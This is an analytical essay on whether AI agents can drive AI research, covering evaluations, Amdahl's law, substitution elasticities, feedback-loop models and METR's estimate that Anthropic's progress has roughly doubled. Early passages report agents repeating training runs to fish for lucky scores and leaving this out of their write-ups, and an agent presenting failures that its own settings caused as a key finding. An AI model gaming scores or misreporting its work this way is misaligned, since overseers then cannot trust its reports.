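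Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. The method also seems to copy earlier ones. Fable 5's method did not help at all. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned it in its write-up. Anthropic's limits on the model may have held back its research, but they don't explain this reporting. Kirgis and colleagues had found no significant cheating of this kind, perhaps because their agents had no score to inflate.

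Newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, appeared to have memorised the SDPO paper but still failed to match its result. Part of the difficulty is therefore getting an idea to work once it is known.

In October, Epoch also gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's daily work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a top score of 65%, shared by Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

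In a second round in November, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

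These models are several months newer than those in the shadow evaluations, and they also tended to stick with their first attempt. The higher top score still suggests fast progress, assuming the two rounds were similarly difficult. Epoch's tasks are specific to one organisation, but its graders knew exactly what good work looked like.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has published the main evidence that models are getting better at steering research. Its measurement starts from real sessions between January and March 2026, in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It has four steps:

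1. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher chose a direction that turned out to be a detour.
2. It showed a model only the work up to that point.
3. The model proposed the next step.
4. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

Anthropic tested nine models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The test used 129 moments, which gives the 64% figure a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

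The figures come only from moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so even a mediocre alternative would often have been better. They do not mean that Claude has better research taste than Anthropic's staff. Anthropic acknowledges this, and ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. The models' proposals won only about 20% of the time in that test.

The two results can be roughly combined. Suppose a share *d* of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong. A model that wins on 64% of detours and 20% of strong decisions wins 0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*) overall. This is more than half only if *d* is above 68%, and a working researcher is unlikely to go wrong that often. A model could still be useful as a second opinion if somebody can tell when to follow its advice.

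Another weakness is that the judge was a Claude model assessing other Claude models. Hong found that models prefer their own output, so the judge could be biased in favour of the models it assessed. The low score on the strong choices shows that it did not always favour the AI. Such a bias would affect comparisons between models less, so the rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone.

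Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In Anthropic's example, tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing, and Claude traced the failure to one obscure setting in about two hours. That takes skill, but the goal of stopping the crashes was clear from the start, while the personas agent had no such target.

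### Which steps still need people?

In most of these tests, people chose the question. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) examined that choice directly by comparing AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. This is evidence against the objection on study design, but for it on the choice of questions. The result may not carry over to AI research, because the comparison was in political economy, where studies usually analyse existing records.

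*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment with similar results. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories posted studies on a shared server and reviewed each other's work. People set the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The paper reports that the agents reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, but had few new ideas. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. That is better behaviour than most agents showed in *Into the Unknown*, perhaps because other agents were checking their work.

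Taken together, the tests suggest the following division of the research cycle in late 2026:

| Step | What agents do alone | What still takes a person |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Suggest plausible directions | Picking one that is worth months of work |
| Forming a hypothesis | Make first guesses much like an expert's | Finding a new approach when the first guesses fail |
| Designing a test | Plan standard studies, sometimes very well | Noticing that a test is too small or artificial to settle the question |
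| Running it | Almost all of the engineering | Checking that the agent did what it reports |
| Judging the result | List many of the faults an expert would find | Deciding which faults are fatal |
| Deciding what to do next | Make local repairs, and sometimes spot a researcher's detour | Abandoning a failing approach |

Agents contribute something at every step in this table, including first hypotheses, but they also need supervision throughout, including when they run experiments. The objection's distinction between having ideas and testing them therefore doesn't fit the table very well. The agents' most consistent weakness is responding to bad results.

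People disagree about how long this division will last. Hall and Myers mention an analysis of "experimental research taste". According to that analysis, AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and already exceeds that of human experts. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's results from the same month, unless the analysis measures something narrower, such as picking the next experiment in a project someone has already defined.

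## Would experiments limit progress even if AI supplied the ideas?

If the next generation of agents learns to abandon failing approaches and to pick questions worth months of work, that would refute the version of the objection that says human ideas were the essential part, but not the version that says experiments drive progress.

In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues against the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems just by thinking about them, which he calls thinkism. He sees nothing that would prevent machines from becoming smarter than people, but he expects that not much would happen the day after one did. "Thinking is only part of science; maybe even a small part," he writes. Kelly argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading every paper on the subject, because the papers don't contain the necessary data, and the experiments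 that would supply it run at the speed of living cells. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

Kelly's examples all involve matter or living things. He accepts that a computer can simulate a cell quickly, but somebody then has to check the simulation against a real cell, which takes time. AI research has less of this problem because a small language model trained as a test is itself a real language model. The main doubt is whether a larger one would behave the same way.

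Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, that even purely digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. They expect this to slow digital experiments less than physical ones.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation can never save more time than that part takes. The same is true of research. If a research cycle takes three days of thinking, four of coding and three of running experiments, an AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would shorten the cycle from ten days to three.

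| What AI makes instant | Thinking | Coding | Experiments | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 days | 4 days | 3 days | 10 days | 1 |
| Coding | 3 days | 0 | 3 days | 6 days | 1.7 |
| Coding and thinking | 0 | 0 | 3 days | 3 days | 3.3 |

If work that takes up a share *p* of the cycle becomes *s* times faster, the whole cycle becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Thinking and coding take up 70% of the cycle in this example. If AI does both ten times faster, the whole cycle becomes 2.7 times faster. If AI does them a thousand times faster, the cycle becomes only 3.3 times faster.

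The ceiling depends heavily on the split between thinking and waiting, and that split is invented. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might make progress 50 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, his guess implies that waiting for computers takes up only about 2% of research time.

An agent can start a second project while it waits for results from the first. If the laboratory has enough chips, the agent will finish more projects, but each line of work still gets a result only every three days. Ho and Whitfill (2025) note in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that some improvements may have to come one after another, so even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes.

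Amdahl's law also takes the amount of experimenting as given, but the ceiling on the speedup depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. An agent that thinks very fast could find flaws in a test before running it, or predict the result and skip the test. If this halved the time spent on experiments, the cycle would take a day and a half, and the speedup would be 6.7.

### Substituting labour for computing power

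Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a laboratory trying to keep its costs down will use σ% more computing power per researcher.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs with a standard formula, called a production function:

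*F* = [γ*K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

*F* is the effective research effort, *K* is experimental compute, and *L* is research labour, whether people or AI supply it. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much that compute matters. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ).

The table shows how much research effort grows when labour increases and computing power stays the same, with γ at 0.5 and both inputs starting at 1.

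| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 | None |

When σ is zero, labour and computing power are needed in fixed proportions, so extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. Between zero and one, more labour increases research effort, but only up to a limit. At one, there is no limit, but doubling labour still less than doubles research effort. Above one, labour can replace computing power so well that a laboratory could in principle do without experiments.

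### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Over that period computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of research costs. A company that needed the two in fixed proportions would have spent a smaller share on computing power as it got cheaper. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes labour and computing power good substitutes.

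They then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. A realistic test has to grow with a company's best models, so they divided research computing power by the amount used to train the company's models. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as they would if they had no good substitute. This time the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

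The two estimates therefore differ on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, and spending data alone can't settle that question.

The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI's was a third of its training computing power in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is fragile too, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe their results as similar across all such checks, even though this one moved the estimate from above one to below one.

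Newer work has not resolved the conflict. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive in September 2026. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The estimate suggests experiments are valuable, but it doesn't show how well more thinking could replace them.

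Ho and Whitfill consider the middle case, where σ is 1. The weight γ then equals computing power's share of research spending, which they put at about two-thirds. With that weight, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by 10, compared with 32 in the table.

Some evidence suggests that companies now value AI labour enough to give up experiments for it. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share may have been tiny, so the new one could still be small. But an agent's thinking uses chips that could have run experiments, which the ten-day example left out.

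For some agents, computing power was not yet the main problem. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* reports that rerunning eight projects on faster chips brought no consistent improvement. The average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the paper attributes this to the agent's poor experimental design. Better agents would presumably make more use of the extra power.

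### Smaller experiments

One reply to the argument that experiments would limit progress is that a laboratory can learn about large models by testing small ones. If a run with a thousandth of the compute reliably predicts the results of a full-sized run, the laboratory can do a thousand tests with the compute that one full-sized run would use.

Methods that help only at large scale are harder to identify in small experiments, but testing at several sizes can sometimes reveal them early. For example, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already growing with scale in Gundlach and colleagues' small runs. Four runs with 1/1,000, 1/300, 1/100 and 1/30 of the final run's compute would together use less than 5% as much compute as the final run.

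But small runs can mislead. They led Kaplan's team to recommend models that were too large for the amount of training text. For some methods, such as reinforcement learning on hard problems, every small run would give the same discouraging result.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on computing power mixed for this reason. They note that researchers can already sometimes extrapolate from very small runs, and that more research might improve the methods. AI could do much of that research with little computing power, but checking the predictions would still take some large runs.

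### Better experiments

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this reduction, and its results match the analysis of experimental research taste that Hall and Myers mention. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models eight unpublished problems in AI research. The tested model described experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote all the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard.

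Claude Opus 5.5 did best, matching the experts' scores about 2.3 times faster in chip time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If that speedup carried over to the ten-day cycle, with thinking and coding already instant, the three days of experiments would shrink to 1.3 days and the overall speedup would rise from 3.3 times to 7.7 times.

This saves time on the same chip, but it doesn't mean that a laboratory could make do with fewer chips, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while extra chips only allow more experiments in each round. The three-month doubling that Hall and Myers mention is in chip time saved. The best models' final scores relative to the experts' had doubled more slowly, every 14.6 months since 2023.

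Jaffe and Sherburn designed the problems to give quick feedback, and every experiment had to fit on one chip. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model would recognise a method that works only in a huge training run. Good judgement can reduce the number of large runs wasted on bad methods, but confirming a good method still takes at least one large run.

### Cheaper experiments

More efficient methods reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as final models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that training efficiency doubles roughly every six months. At that rate, a three-day experiment would take less than a day after a year, without new chips. Full training runs, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more, would shorten too. A company can also keep improving one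 model through post-training, without training a new one from scratch, but nobody knows how much improvement this can produce.

A company gets this benefit only if it keeps training models of the same ability. If it instead uses the savings to build better models, as companies usually have, the test and the full-sized run gain by the same factor. Whitfill and Wu point out that the number of frontier-sized experiments then stays the same.

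Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken the reply further. By their estimates, as Cunningham and colleagues report them, pretraining methods became about 2.5 times more efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. The compute needed for small experiments therefore falls more slowly than the headline figures imply.

### Davidson's argument that the limit comes late

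Davidson challenges the whole argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He was responding to Epoch AI, which had used an estimate of σ taken from American manufacturing. If that estimate of about 0.7 held for AI research, the research could reach only roughly six times its present speed, however many brilliant AI researchers were added.

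Davidson gives several reasons to distrust the borrowed number. In factory studies, the ratio of labour to equipment typically changes by a factor of about two, whereas AI could change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also cover additional workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best researcher rather than its typical one. Finally, a laboratory needs only one route to succeed, so if large experiments become the obstacle, it can work on scaffolds or data instead.

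He considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the limit has little effect until labour has increased greatly. With ten times the labour, the table gives a speedup of 2.8 at the lower end of the range and 3.2 at the upper end. With a thousand times the labour, the upper figure is about three times the lower one, though even the lower one would mean research at ten times its present speed. With a million times the labour, the speedups are 24 and 1,000.

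The choice of range is the weak point, because Davidson bases it on what he and the AI researchers he talked to imagine abundant labour could do, which nobody has measured. He gives only a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone could, in less than a year, match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power.

Davidson also argues that frontier-sized experiments can't be essential, because progress hasn't slowed even though the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of them for ten years. For example, if the largest training runs grow 4.1-fold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold, the number of such runs the chips could perform falls by about a fifth each year.

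The evidence on scale weakens this argument because training runs kept growing throughout those ten years. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals *T* times the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training computing power. With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further has no effect until the company gets more chips. Progress could then look steady while training runs grew, but stop soon after they stopped growing. The real relationship is probably less extreme, and researchers who couldn't get more chips might look for methods that suit small runs.

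### Chips and factories

Kelly's argument is much stronger for hardware. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Genewein and colleagues list limits that more thinking can't remove, such as the speed of chemical reactions, the time it takes to move heavy objects, and systems too complex to simulate accurately.

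Suppose a new generation of chips takes two years, six months for design and eighteen for manufacturing, testing and installation. An AI that did all the design instantly would make the process only 1.3 times as fast. It might also design better chips or find a quicker way to test them, but the factory would still have to make them.

The supply of chips also determines how many digital experiments the world can run. If thinking were a poor substitute for experiments, slow chip production would eventually hold back software research. That would limit the pace of progress but not necessarily stop it. Even if σ were zero, research effort could grow as fast as the supply of experimental compute, provided there was enough labour to use it. If that supply grew in line with the world's stock of AI chips, research effort would more than triple each year. But if useful experiments had to grow as fast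 as the largest training runs, much or all of the extra compute would go into making each experiment bigger.

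## Could faster testing of human ideas be enough for self-sustaining progress?

Suppose every new idea in AI research has to come from a person. AI could still speed up its own development by testing those ideas faster, because some of them would make the next model faster at testing. Whether the gains would keep growing or die away depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

### A loop with a threshold

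Cunningham and colleagues model this process as a loop. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which makes AI models more capable, and more capable models help find better methods. The basic model holds the number of researchers and chips fixed to isolate the loop's effect.

The strength of each link is its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one percent. Three elasticities matter:

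- *s*, the self-feedback elasticity, is the effect of present efficiency on the amount of improvement each year, apart from any help from AI. Old methods can suggest new ones, but the easy ones also run out.
- *r* is the effect of AI capability on the amount of improvement each year.
- *c* is the effect of efficiency on capability.

Acceleration sustains itself if *s* + *r* × *c* is greater than 1.

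Suppose *s* = 0.2, *r* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5. A 1% rise in efficiency makes models 0.5% more capable, which adds 0.4% to each year's improvement. Self-feedback adds another 0.2%, for a total of 0.6%. Since efficiency has risen by 1% but the yearly improvement has risen by only 0.6%, each improvement is a smaller percentage of efficiency, and growth slows down. If AI were twice as helpful, with *r* = 1.6, the total would be 0.2% + 1.6 × 0.5% = 1%. Efficiency would then grow by the same percentage every year, and with any higher total, growth would speed up.

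The table shows how long efficiency would take to double under different totals, if the first doubling took six months.

| *s* + *r* × *c* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no help from AI) | 10 months | 74 years | 172 years |
| 0.6 | 8 months | 6 years | 23 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 7 weeks | 3 years |

A loop below the threshold can still be very valuable. With a total of 0.6, progress slows, but a thousandfold gain takes 23 years instead of 172. At 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into four years, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict mathematical sense. Because infinite growth is impossible, no real total could stay at 1.2 forever.

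### Ideas get harder to find

The self-feedback elasticity has been below one wherever economists have looked. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists compared the growth of several technologies with the number of people working on them. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. The economists found a similar pattern in farming and medicine.

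Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, and research effort doubled about four times. If twice the effort produces twice the progress, these figures imply that *s* was roughly 0.8. A fairly weak loop, contributing 0.2, would have kept chips improving at the same rate without any new researchers.

AI needs a strong feedback loop to sustain its own progress. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and the research effort behind it have both roughly tripled each year. If so, each doubling of efficiency means the next doubling takes about twice as much research effort.

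Bloom's finding implies that a constant research effort produces slower and slower progress. Some take this to mean that self-improvement must stall, but each new model in this loop adds to the research effort, so the outcome depends on whether these additions are large enough to offset the slowdown.

### Where the need for people comes in

The condition for self-sustaining progress doesn't require AI to have ideas. The elasticity *r* measures only how much faster methods improve as AI gets better, and both faster testing and original thinking can raise it. An AI that only tests human ideas could therefore push *r* above the threshold, but *r* would have to stay above it as testing gets faster.

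Progress would not stay self-sustaining if each test had to wait for a person. Suppose people spend three days of a ten-day research cycle on ideas and AI does the rest in seven. At first, making the AI's part 1% faster shortens the cycle by 0.7%. Once that part is ten times faster, it takes only 0.7 of the remaining 3.7 days, and making it another 1% faster shortens the cycle by 0.19%. If *r* started at 1.6, it would now be about 0.43, and the total would have dropped from 1.0 to 0.42. Amdahl's law applies here again, since the three days of human work limit the cycle to 3.3 times its original speed.

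Faster testing could be enough if it partly made up for a shortage of ideas. Suppose research effort equals ideas^0.3 × testing^0.7. Progress would stop without human ideas, but a 1% increase in testing would always add 0.7% to research effort, however much testing the laboratory already does, so *r* wouldn't fall. Progress could then keep accelerating even if the number of people supplying ideas stayed fixed.

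The objection therefore requires both that new ideas come only from people and that extra testing soon becomes nearly useless unless the supply of ideas grows with it.

Real research probably falls somewhere between these cases. A laboratory that can test quickly can try mediocre ideas it would once have dismissed, and more variations of each good one. Surprising results also help people think of new ideas. Anthropic's staff already have more ideas than they can pursue, which suggests that, for now, progress is limited more by testing than by ideas. But if testing becomes ten times faster, a ten-year backlog lasts only one year, and the ideas get worse along the way because a sensible laboratory tries its best ones first.

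Another possibility is that AI speeds up only some kinds of improvement. Suppose half the cost of training comes from steps that agents can improve using an automatic check, and half from steps that only people can improve. If the agents make their half ten times cheaper, the total cost falls to 55% of what it was. Even if they made it free, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, a kernel that already runs at half the chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

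The loop also depends only on the abilities that help improve algorithms. AI could therefore improve quickly at programming, mathematics and optimisation, where results are easy to check, while its judgement in other areas improved slowly. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. An AI that tests ideas quickly but isn't creative would also be most likely to produce the narrow kind.

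### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In Epoch AI's data, a one-point gain goes with roughly 15% more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that making methods 15% more efficient would also raise the score by one point. Since *s* is close to zero, those better methods make the next improvement about 15% harder to find. A model that scores one point higher therefore has to make research at least 15% more productive for progress to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15% to meet that condition.

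The estimated actual gain is about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher. Between the two releases, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

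Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so the loop may have been even weaker. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more pessimistic. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he cites the same model but concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that impressive benchmark results bring sharply diminishing returns in real research, that progress gets harder over time, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources.

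In the model, a loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak corresponds to a productivity gain of 1.5% to 3% per point. Over 16 points, productivity would rise by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6, whereas staff reported a fourfold gain. The two verdicts therefore differ mainly on how much the existing models help, and neither depends on whether AI can be original. Naam accepts that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. He also wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, six weeks before the best evidence on this came out.

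### What the code figures show

The fourfold figure is weak evidence because it is self-reported. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt explains that, taken literally, it would mean Anthropic benefited as much from AI as it would if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings. He thought this very unlikely.

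Software developers have misjudged how AI affects their speed before. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that some of the same developers took 18% less time with AI and that newly recruited developers took 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR thinks the true gain may be much larger, because the trial missed some of the developers and tasks that benefited most.

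Records of merged code avoid the problem of self-reports. In the last quarter of 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code at Anthropic, the average contributor there merged 2.5 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. This rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that producing eight times as much code makes researchers about 2.8 times as fast if they used to spend half their time coding, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him. The estimate comes from a standard economic formula, which gives a speedup of 8^0.5. The result changes surprisingly little with different assumptions about how well code can replace other work. If the two replace each other poorly, for example, researchers must have shifted time from coding to other tasks, so their coding speed must have risen by much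 more than eight times.

Kwa's calculation fits the objection closely because he assumes that AI helps only with code. Even so, his central estimate is that researchers work about 2.5 times faster.

The most serious doubt is whether the new code is worth as much as the old. In the early 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for similar tasks when they used AI. If that still applied, Kwa's estimate would fall to about 2. People also have AI write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. One example from METR's staff is a program that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other.

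Research depends on experimental compute as well as labour, so it speeds up less than the researchers do. Kwa uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, if researchers work 2.8 times faster, research goes 1.8 times faster. To double the pace of research, they would have to work about 3.5 times faster.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

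In November 2026, METR published the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up a leading AI company. METR had unusually good access for an outside group. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of Claude for the analysis. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

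METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
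| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Nearly all of these figures point to some acceleration, but its size depends heavily on the method. METR offers two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean part of the apparent acceleration wasn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

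How steady recent progress looks also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could see steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. That interpretation is hard to maintain when internal models are included, but outsiders can't test those models.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is much less sure about late 2025, when other factors probably played a larger part. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

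Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", which Anthropic said could help its competitors move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. The 80% figure is therefore an informed judgement rather than a measurement that others can repeat.

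In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version called a doubling plausible, and that METR calculated from one of its leading indicators that the pace had risen 1.97-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

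Tadepalli (2026) gives AI less of the credit. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, he argues that when AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments. This research compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. If both labour and research compute grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain under Greenblatt's formula, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half once the extra chips are counted. His argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than figures on what it did.

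Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which came from training on problems with checkable answers. People developed that method, so one good human idea can speed up progress without a feedback loop.

### Faster is not the same as self-sustaining

Even if METR's figures are right, they don't show that the loop has crossed the threshold. Anthropic bought more chips and hired more people throughout the period, but the condition is about what would happen without more of either. Kwa estimates that tripling a company's compute each year raises its effective research effort about 1.6-fold a year, before any help from AI. A doubled pace could also be temporary, lasting only until agents have made the improvements they can. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck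 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

A company may not need to cross the threshold to keep accelerating. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which the company spends on chips to make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to a larger version of their model, where it can push the total above one even if the software loop is too weak. Progress would then keep speeding up, but only with more computing power. The economic loop is slower than the software loop and can break in more places. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

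A tester of human ideas could take part in this loop indefinitely, since customers pay for useful models whoever thought of the training method.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material, draws a much more dramatic conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubled pace to how much faster the researchers must be working:

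1. Models get better through both more training compute and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods must be improving more than twice as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, which is 4 to 9 times.
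3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need still more help to maintain it, perhaps 10 times as much labour as they would provide alone.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The second step depends heavily on the weights. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, the range is 3.5 to 7.4 times. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill suggest, the range rises to 8 to 27 times. If the true pace is 1.4 times the old one, all these figures are much smaller.

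A tenfold speedup would also be hard to reconcile with the objection. In Kwa's formula, AI that helped only with code would have to raise code output a hundredfold to make researchers ten times faster, and the last published figure was an eightfold increase. So either researchers are getting much less than ten times faster, or AI is helping with much more than writing and running their experiments.

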